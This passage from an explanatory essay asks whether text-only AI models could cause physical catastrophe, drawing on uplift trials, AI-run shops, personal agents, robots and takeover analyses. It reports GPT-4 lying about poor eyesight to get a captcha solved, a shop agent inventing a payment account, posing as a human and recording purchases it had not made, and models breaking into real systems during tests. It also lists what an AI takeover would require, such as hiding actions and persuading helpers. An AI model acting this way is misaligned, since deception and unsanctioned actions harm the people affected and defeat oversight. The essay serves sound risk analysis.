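A trained biologist could get more out of the same text than a beginner, because the biologist already has the manual skills, asks more precise questions and can spot a wrong ingredient before wasting a week on it. If so, models will become useful to trained people well before they help beginners finish the work, and a trial of beginners would reveal the risk late. Past attackers were often trained. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science.

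Those who defend testing beginners argue that beginners far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million wants to kill millions of people. A country of 300 million would have 300 such people, while a group of 200,000 biologists with doctorates would have 0.2 on average. Each expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to be equally dangerous. That is possible if almost all of the 300 would fail, so the argument depends on the beginners' success rate, which trials like this one try to measure. Experts also have less to gain from a model's help because they already know much of what it could teach them.

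METR's post also says that trials with experts are necessary and that work on them should begin now. These trials will be harder to run than trials with beginners, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure. Experts also differ from one another far more than beginners do. A study could account for this by having each expert do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, and comparing that expert's two results.

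The beginners' trial was also easier in some ways than working in secret, and harder in others. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory, equipment and materials, which someone working in secret would have to obtain. But participants couldn't email anyone, post a question on a forum or study at home, and they had only eight weeks. According to the post on METR's site, many people may also be slow to learn to use a model well, so a trial might underestimate what models can do for someone with more practice.

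Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but can't yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic holds this view with some uncertainty, and "meaningfully help" is not an estimate of how often such a person would succeed. Estimating that would require giving people with that background a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty and counting how many finished.

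## How cut off from the physical world is a text-only model?

The models in the laboratory trial produced only text, but they got plenty of feedback from the beginners' reports and photographs. How much a text-only model can do, and how much it learns about the results, depends on who or what receives its text.

Suppose someone asks a model to get them a kettle. The model can write a sentence recommending one, or it can write a command that a shopping program treats as an order. Both are text, but only the command gets a kettle delivered. AI agents work by writing such commands. Ordinary software carries out each one and adds the result to what the model reads next. This expands what the model can do without making it more intelligent.

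### From a single answer to commands for machines

The table lists the main places a model's text can go.

| Where the text goes | What information comes back | How soon | Who can interrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a reader who never replies | None | Never | The reader, by ignoring it |
| To a user who keeps talking | Whatever the user notices and mentions | Minutes to days | The user |
| To people the model persuades or pays | Their reports and photographs | Hours to weeks | Those people, their employers, whoever supplies the money |
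| To a computer that runs it as code | Results and error messages | Usually seconds | Whoever controls the computer |
| To shops and inboxes | Receipts and replies, later the goods | Seconds to weeks | The account holder, the bank, the seller, the recipient |
| To a machine | Sensor readings and camera images | A fraction of a second to days | The machine's operator, if there is time |

These arrangements overlap. An agent may write code that orders shelves and then email a person to put them up. Arrangements lower in the table don't always provide better feedback. A model may learn more about the physical world from a user's photo of a failed experiment than from a receipt.

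Someone who follows a single answer can still watch what happens, but can't ask the model about a problem it failed to foresee.

Code usually gives the quickest feedback. Someone who tries one thing a day and reports back gives a model about 30 rounds of feedback in a month, while a program that takes ten seconds to run can give as many in five minutes. That speed leaves people little time to step in, so whoever controls the computer has to set limits beforehand. Code can also affect systems beyond the computer that runs it. During security tests in 2026, AI models affected real outside systems that their instructions had described as simulated.

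But running code mostly returns information about software. A program can confirm that an email was sent but not that the recipient understood it. A shop's website can confirm an order for a pump, but someone has to try the pump to find out whether it fits.

### People in place of robots

A common objection to worrying about language models is that a dangerous AI would have to affect the physical world and not just write in a text window. Häggström (2023), in *AI risk as a global environmental problem*, answers that an AI without robots has "an excellent alternative: humans". He considers social manipulation the key ability for making use of them.

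One of Häggström's examples comes from early tests of OpenAI's GPT-4. The model needed to get past a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. A researcher operated a freelancing website for the model, which claimed to have poor eyesight and got a worker there to solve the puzzle. Häggström also quotes the testers' conclusion that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own.

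A model may not need to manipulate anyone, since people will do most ordinary jobs for whoever pays. But people are less obedient than robots. They refuse some jobs, put off others, and may say they have finished when they haven't. A false report like that gives the model no reason to try again.

Refusals matter least when many people could do the job. If each freelancer has a 10% chance of accepting and the model asks 20 of them, the chance that at least one accepts is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). But every request shows part of the plan to another person. If each of the 20 has a 2% chance of becoming suspicious and telling someone, the chance that at least one does is 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰). So a model could hire people for innocent work much more easily than for work that looks wrong.

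A text-only model could try to avoid suspicion by splitting a job into harmless-looking tasks for different people. But people who don't know what a task is for are less likely to notice that it's the wrong one, so the model gives up some of the feedback they could have provided.

### Project Vend

Project Vend tested how well a model can act through other people. Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had a model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. In the first phase, in early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers through Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could search the web for suppliers and send messages asking for physical help. Andon Labs' staff stocked the shop and also acted as the wholesaler, but did not tell the model about this second role.

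The shop lost money. According to Anthropic, the model ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes at a loss, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account it had invented. For part of two days it claimed to be a person and said it would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

Lack of feedback does not explain all of this, because customers kept telling the model about its mistakes and it did not reliably change what it did. One employee asked why the shop offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. The model replied that this was a good point and announced an end to discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It had to rely on notes because the shop's full history was too long for it to process at once, and Anthropic lists learning and memory among the model's main problems.

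The second phase went much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on, while the business added machines in New York and London. Sales were still small, and Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives a total of just over $14,000 for its seven vending machines.

Several things had changed at once, so it is hard to say what made the difference. Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It also gave the model a customer database, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. One of the most useful changes was a rule requiring the model to check prices and delivery times before promising anything. Better feedback probably helped, since a shopkeeper who can see what an item cost is less likely to sell it at a loss.

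Anthropic also added a second model as the shopkeeper's manager. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the business may have improved despite the manager, which was the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots.

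In the second phase, people checked every purchase and still did all the physical work. They also gave the models both false and useful information. One employee convinced the shopkeeper, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the manager, and the model ended up announcing that a member of staff was now the chief executive of the business. But when both models were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be bought months later, another employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Someone also pointed out that the $10 an hour the shopkeeper had offered for a security guard was below California's minimum wage.

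*Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated a machine in their newsroom into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

By June 2026 Lukas Petersson, the head of Andon Labs, doubted that people could run the original vending machine much better than the AI did. He has an interest in saying so, but he also told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that the AI does best when the business is simple. About 25 journalists at *Fortune* tried to trip up an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for an upcoming conference. It turned down a request backed by a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But when dozens of requests came in at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in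 time.

That mistake could have made even a good plan fail. The agent relied mainly on its own records to know what had happened, and they were wrong. Someone who could see the empty table would have noticed sooner.

### A shop and a café with human staff

In a larger trial in April 2026, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It ran the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. It was told to make a profit but had not made one by August. According to Slashdot, a reporter who visited in September found no customers.

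In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs called this the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a person, as The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and kept giving warnings and arranging training. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. People at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

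Luna got real work done by offering people ordinary jobs, without any of the manipulation Häggström had in mind. However, Andon Labs was the workers' legal employer and guaranteed their pay, so they could trust the company even if they didn't trust the AI. An AI without such a company behind it might find fewer people willing to work for it.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, managed by an agent called Mona. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of the first weeks. Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, and they told it the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

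Most baristas would have known not to order those eggs, because they could see the kitchen. The café had a working feedback loop, since Mona could change the plan once the staff told it about the problem. But that loop depended on people who understood the goal and wanted the café to do well. Baristas hired to follow orders without knowing what the eggs were for might simply have put them in the oven.

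### Personal agents that send email and buy things

Shops run by AI are still experiments, but anyone with a modest budget can now use an agent that acts through their accounts. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on what the user gives them access to. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for people paying at least $100 a month and extended them to its $20 plan on 2 December.

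OpenAI's Dots are AI agents that each have their own computer in the cloud and keep working when the user has closed the app. Keverenge (2026) explains in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that a Dot can watch for flats within a budget, or notice that something the user bought has gone on sale and ask before requesting a refund. Dots will soon have their own email addresses. Meta's Muse, a rival, does some of the same things for free.

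A Dot gets feedback from websites and from replies to its emails, often within minutes. The user can see what it is doing and remove tasks. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that users can also set rules for what a Dot may do on its own, and that a separate check runs before it acts. For purchases, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system that requires a security check every time and never shows the agent the card details. The user reviews the items and the total, then approves the purchase with something like a fingerprint (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). Some retailers ban AI agents altogether.

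These restrictions come from permissions, not from the model's use of text, since an approved order and a blocked one may contain the same words. The permissions can also change, and Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more of their purchases over time.

OpenAI measures progress on such work with LifeVal, a test of 169 everyday tasks such as shopping for food and finding a nursery. The Korean-language post *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026) gives average scores of 49.3% for GPT-5.2 and 80.6% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 had already scored 80.0%, so most of the improvement came before GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has not published the full task list or the marking method, so it is hard to judge how much a score of 80% would mean in someone's life.

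### Robots

AI models can also send commands directly to machines, as GPT-5 did in the Ginkgo study. That laboratory had equipment built for the purpose, but most physical work happens in messier surroundings.

Anthropic tested its models on an off-the-shelf four-legged robot. In August 2025, two teams of employees who weren't robotics experts tried to connect to the robot, write software to control it and make it fetch a beach ball. One team had help from Claude Opus 4.1, and the other had only the internet. The model couldn't do the job alone because it got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

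Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, gave the work to Claude Opus 4.7 without a human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both teams had finished, the times were:

| Who did the work | Total time |
|---|---|
| People with the internet only | 361 minutes |
| People with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes |
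| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Much of the model's code worked the first time, which is good evidence that a model can get an unfamiliar machine running quickly, though a team of robotics experts would presumably also have beaten the volunteers' times.

The model still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball, in position to push it back, but controlled the push poorly. To do this well, a robot has to notice that the ball has strayed, work out how the last push caused the error, and adjust the next one. People steering the robot by hand managed it after some practice. The volunteers' programs failed in the same way as the model's, but a researcher with more robotics experience wrote one that worked. Ilie and colleagues think it very likely that current models could write one too, given more time and better supporting software.

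Finer movements are harder still. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds AI models for robots, trained its latest model on chores such as turning a sock inside out, using a key and washing a greasy pan. In the company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the robots succeeded 52% of the time on average. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new training data each. A robot that had to do five such tasks in a row, with no second attempts, would succeed only about 4% of the time (0.52⁵).

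For comparison, Physical Intelligence gave the same training to a standard model that had learned from images and text but not from robots, and it completed none of the tasks. The company argues that models can't pick up such skills from text on the web, because nobody posts instructions for how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan. Tacit knowledge is a bigger obstacle for a robot than for a clumsy human beginner, who already knows how to pick up a sponge.

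The company's own model controls the robot's movements, so it isn't text-only. But a text-only model doesn't need that skill if it can give orders to a robot that has it, just as Luna didn't need hands to stock shelves. Text-only models will therefore be able to do more as robots become more reliable, even if the models stay the same. The results are a year old and come from a company with an interest in them, but they suggest that people are still much better than robots at carrying out a model's instructions.

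### Where the text-only premise still holds

The original premise is that a model writes a plan, nothing it writes has any effect until a person acts on it, and it never receives information about the result. That still describes many everyday uses of AI. Someone may ask a chatbot how to fix a tap and never mention the tap again. A company may have a model translate thousands of documents without telling it whether the translations were good. A person can run a downloaded model on a computer without internet access and ask it a single question.

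The premise that a text-only model is cut off from the physical world does not generally fit an ordinary chatbot, because the user can report what happened, for example that the tap is still leaking. It fits agents that run code, control machines or use someone's accounts even less well.

Whether the premise holds therefore depends on how someone uses a model, and usually can't be determined from the model alone. OpenAI runs some tasks for Dots on the same GPT-6 models that can answer a single question in a chat. A user can move from one arrangement to the other in a few minutes by connecting an inbox, without changing the model.

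Sceptics can still make the narrower argument that agents get limited feedback from the physical world. Luna had cameras and Mona had helpful staff, but both missed things that anyone standing in the room would have seen. An agent with a bank card and an email address may receive confirmation of its order within seconds but no information about what is in the box.

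## Could a text-only model still cause a physical catastrophe?

Suppose the sceptics are right that any single plan will probably fail, and that someone following a model's instructions for causing a catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of success. The overall risk also depends on how many people try and what happens after each failure.

### Many attempts at long odds

If 1,000 people each make one independent attempt with a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

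That figure holds only if nobody reacts to the failures. Suppose instead that the attempts come one after another, and each failure has a 10% chance of provoking a response that prevents all further attempts. Then there will be only about ten attempts on average, and the chance that one of them succeeds is about 1%.

More generally, if each attempt succeeds with probability p and each failure ends all further attempts with probability q, the chance of an eventual success is

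p/(p + q − pq)

as long as there is no other limit on the number of attempts. When q is much larger than p, this is roughly p/q, so halving the chance of an effective response does as much damage as doubling the quality of the plans. With p at 0.1% and at most 1,000 attempts, the results are:

| Chance that a failure ends all further attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 63% |
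| 0.1% | 43% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |

Two people could therefore agree that any one plan has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and still disagree widely about the danger if they expect different responses to failure.

An action counts as a response in this calculation only if it stops people besides the one who failed. Arresting that person removes only one of the thousand. An AI company can do more by blocking similar requests from all its users, though nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A supplier can stop selling a material to customers it hasn't checked.

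Someone also has to recognise the failure for what it was, and a plan can fail so completely that it provokes no response. In 1993 people in Tokyo complained about a foul smell from a building that belonged to the cult Aum Shinrikyo. The cult had been spraying anthrax from the roof. There were no known infections, and the authorities didn't find out about the anthrax until after the cult's subway attack two years later.

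Attempts based on one model's advice would also tend to share its mistakes. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the model has misunderstood something that ruins every version of its plan, and that otherwise each attempt works 10% of the time. Each attempt still has a 0.1% chance of success overall, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is now only about 1%, even if nobody responds to the failures. METR's agents often failed the same task six times out of six, which suggests that shared mistakes are more realistic than full independence.

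A shared flaw also changes how much a response reduces the risk. In this example, a 10% chance of stopping everyone after each failure only lowers the risk from about 1% to about 0.5%, because a workable plan has a roughly even chance of succeeding before anyone stops the attempts.

On the other hand, people can learn from failures. If each failure doubled the next attempt's chance of success, the original 1% risk with a 10% chance of being stopped would rise to about 42%. Nobody improves that steadily, and strangers working in secret can't easily share what they learn. But a single group that keeps trying can learn from its own mistakes, and so can a model's users if they report back to it.

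Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, applied similar arithmetic to the survival of civilisation. He imagined N people who know how to end it, each with the same probability P of doing so in any year. The time until there is an even chance that one of them has done it is

ln(0.5) / (N ln(1 − P))

With 3,000 molecular biologists and a chance of one in a million each, the answer is 231 years. With 30,000 biologists, it is 23 years. Adding a superintelligence no more dangerous than the 3,000 biologists shortens the 231 years by only 28 days. Sotos concludes that people should worry less about superintelligence than about dangerous technology that humans already control.

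These numbers are illustrations, and the formula ignores any response to failed attempts. The conclusion also depends heavily on P. Sotos considers a machine with a much higher P, 5% a year, and adding it to the 3,000 biologists would cut the 231 years to about 13. He argues that 50,000 dangerous people would be just as bad and are likely to exist sooner than such a machine. A text-only model would mainly affect N, the number of people who know how to do great harm, because good instructions could increase it.

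### Mass harm, extinction and control

People use the word "catastrophe" for goals that need very different plans. An attack meant to kill many people can go partly wrong and still be a disaster, and it doesn't have to reach anyone in particular. A plan to kill everyone has to reach isolated villages and the crews of submarines. A plan for an AI to take control and keep running would also have to secure electricity, working chips and someone or something to maintain both.

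Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario requires machinery nobody has built, partly because the AI's goal is to take control. Evidence that this machinery would fail at the first attempt doesn't show that cruder plans would fail too. Even *Making Nanobots* accepts that there are probably easier ways to kill everyone.

In 2025, a team at RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether AI could cause human extinction. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes the findings in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

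The world has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Launching all of them would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought that engineered diseases could come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either. Much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, but an AI would have to get them produced on an enormous scale without inspectors stopping it.

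So the team found extinction very hard to bring about but couldn't rule it out. Vermeer lists four things an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people, since finishing the job would take further action after society collapsed

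He adds that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident.

A text-only model could get control of physical systems only through people or software. But RAND's conditions are for extinction, and a smaller catastrophe requires much less. A model that helps a person commit mass murder doesn't need its own objective or a way to survive without humans. The nuclear scenario and the 99.99% lethal disease would each be by far the worst disaster in history, though RAND counts both as failures because they fall short of extinction.

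Critics of the study object that extinction need not happen in a single event. An AI that had taken control of the world would have no reason to hurry, and it could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides. This is a fair reason not to treat survivors as safe, but it assumes that the AI has already taken control.

### What would a takeover require?

In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum (2024) asked whether the language models of the time could take control. He described two kinds of takeover. In a rapid takeover, one AI quickly becomes far more capable and overpowers everyone. In a gradual takeover, people hand more and more of the economy and its infrastructure to AI systems because this works well, until people can no longer manage without those systems.

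The sceptics' argument about untested plans applies mainly to a rapid takeover. A gradual one doesn't require anything to work the first time, since people would try each new use of AI and keep the ones that succeeded. It might not involve a plan at all. If an AI did try to steer events over decades, Barak and Edelman's doubts about long-range strategy would apply to it. People would also have years to notice and change course, though they might not want to while the benefits kept coming.

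Baum took six capabilities from earlier theories of AI takeover and added a seventh condition, dangerous goals. His simplified formula for the risk R is

R = P_T × P_K

where P_T is the probability that the AI is able to take over, which depends on the six capabilities, and P_K is the probability that it would then do so with catastrophic results. He warns that the seven characteristics may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

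In 2024 Baum concluded that the probability of the models of the time being able to take over was low, "perhaps very low". He considered planning their most important weakness. For example, researchers had asked GPT-4 for a sentence that still made sense with its words in reverse order, and it produced "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we". Baum did not put the probability at zero because models might have abilities nobody had found, or might hide them, and because nobody knows exactly what a takeover requires.

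Much of this is now out of date:

| Capability | Language models in 2024, according to Baum | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing its own intelligence | Small gains in narrow fields | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks |
| Strategic planning | Failure on simple planning tasks | Agents finish some software tasks that take a person a week, but lose track of orders and rules when running shops |
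| Social manipulation | Some skill at deception, weakened by invented facts | Agents recruit staff, but customers also manipulate the agents |
| Hacking | A tool for human hackers | Models have broken into real systems by themselves during tests |
| Developing new technology | A tool for human researchers | GPT-5 designed thousands of experiments, with people running the laboratory |
| Economic productivity | Some promise, but uncertain | AI does much of the routine work in some jobs, but Luna's shop had not made a profit by August |

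*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a critic's list of complaints about Anthropic that includes the 26% figure. The figure is the company's own estimate, and people still supervise the work.

The gaps have narrowed most in hacking and AI research, where models were once only tools but now do some of the work on their own. They have narrowed less in managing physical projects. This is roughly what the sceptics would predict, since a shop often lacks the quick feedback that software gives.

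Baum recommended watching for signs that AI systems were gaining these capabilities, and thought that more aggressive regulation might be unwarranted until such signs appeared. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, in its summary of his paper *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, also suggests that a language model is most likely to contribute to a takeover as one part of a larger system. Researchers had already combined a language model with planning software to play *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and betray each other. The planning software made up for the language model's weakness at strategy.

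### When people supply the plan

A person can make up for that weakness too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that AI could threaten humanity's future if it has advanced capabilities, can make and carry out plans, and understands what power would let it do. But people could supply the planning and understanding. For example, an intelligence agency could use a model that is brilliant at hacking and persuasion but has no goals of its own. The agency would decide when to act, when to hide and how to respond to resistance.

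The Stuxnet computer worm is a smaller example of such a division of labour. Its makers did the planning, and the worm, which had no intelligence of its own, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. But it also supports the sceptics, since its makers reportedly tested it on similar centrifuges first.

One objection is that this is the familiar problem of a dangerous tool in the wrong hands. Advanced AI differs from most such tools because the same model could help with many kinds of attack, and copying it costs almost nothing. Another objection is that a person and a model working together have all three of Carlsmith's properties, so his argument already covers them. That may be true, but it matters whether the person or the model supplies each property. If a person has to buy materials and recruit helpers, police can investigate and arrest that person, which they can't do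 with a model. People can also direct only so many projects at once, which limits how much harm they can do this way.

For misuse, the claim that a text-only model couldn't cause a catastrophe depends on its text providing too little uplift, meaning that it adds too little to what dangerous people could already do. The trial with beginners gives some support for this, at least for the models of mid-2025. It is weaker evidence about a government or a well-funded group, which would have trained staff, its own laboratories and time to test each part of the plan.

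### Accidents

Some disasters happen without any harmful plan, so they could happen even if harmful plans usually fail. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers of the North American air defence command, and its screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found no missiles and ended the alert. The false report was only information, but people with nuclear weapons had to decide whether to believe it.

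Feedback prevented a disaster in that case. Poor feedback protects the public when the goal is harmful, because the plan is more likely to fail, but it makes an accident more likely when someone is trying to do something useful with dangerous equipment.

AI models have since made the opposite mistake, treating real systems as part of an exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

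In separate tests, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

None of this caused a physical catastrophe. The models also had tools for attacking computers, which an ordinary chatbot lacks, and they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. But the incidents are some evidence that dangerous activity is hard to detect. One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August, even though it had a complete record of what the model did. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. An outsider trying to detect a dangerous project would usually have much less information.

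### Can defenders keep up?

Defenders also have AI, and unlike most attackers, they can use good laboratories openly, share their results and get help from governments. If AI makes each attack more likely to succeed but also makes it more likely that someone will notice a failed attack and stop the others, the overall risk could stay the same or fall.

The usual reply is that defence takes time. Scientists published the Covid virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Moderna made its first batch of vaccine within weeks, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December, when the official worldwide death toll had passed 1.6 million. Most of the delay came from testing and manufacturing, which a cleverer vaccine designer could not have skipped.

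The sceptics' own argument supports this reply. If intelligence can't replace experiments, an AI can't instantly invent a reliable weapon or a reliable cure. Attackers and defenders both need time to run experiments, but attackers can run theirs before anyone else knows there is a problem.

Defenders can also start early by preparing measures that work against many attacks. Better ventilation, for example, reduces the spread of airborne diseases that nobody has identified yet. Sotos favours this approach, arguing that people should assume the worst about whoever or whatever is in charge of dangerous technology and limit how much damage the technology can do. Stalin was able to have about a million people killed in two years because he controlled the Soviet security services, and Sotos writes that the same brain could not have done it in Switzerland.

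Sotos also points out that even a superintelligence with a perfect plan may need physical things that don't exist yet and take time to make. The delay gives defenders an opportunity if they notice what is happening. A text-only model would be especially exposed during this period because it would have to rely on people or companies to make them.

### How high is the risk now?

Most experts who have assessed current models think they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would need to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, resisting shutdown and gaining access to real-world systems. Users can give them some of that access.

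Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) that nobody has noticed. It considers catastrophic harm from misalignment less likely when customers use the models than when the company uses them internally. However, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that models will tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" in February to "low" in August, and attributed the change to the security incidents.

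In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to safeguards or to training that makes models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

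The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing.

If the METR researchers are right, the present reassurance will weaken as models improve, unless safeguards and training improve too. That reassurance rests on what models can't do yet, whereas the sceptics claim that intelligence can't make up for missing feedback. A more capable model might overcome today's limits but still be held back by missing feedback.

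METR reached a similar view about another danger, that AI will speed up AI research so much that people lose track of the risks. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. SiliconANGLE describes this threshold as AI doubling the pace of progress, and reports that Anthropic believed its models had not crossed it but was less confident than before.

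Biological weapons are more worrying because a model can help a person misuse it even if it can't carry out the whole plan. In October Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had strong biological safeguards because it had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", and that it had detected and blocked potential attempts to use its models for bioweapons. His message, which Mowshowitz quotes, defended Anthropic's safety record and gave no success rates.

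This is consistent with the trial in which beginners gained little, because Anthropic's models have improved greatly since mid-2025. It also fits the company's September judgement that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help people with basic technical training.

Amodei's message suggests that the number of people willing to try, in the earlier calculation, is above zero, and that a company can stop some of them before they get far. A company can do this only with models it runs itself. Someone who asks a downloaded model the same questions on their own computer leaves no record with any company, and may go unnoticed until they order materials or make a visible mistake.
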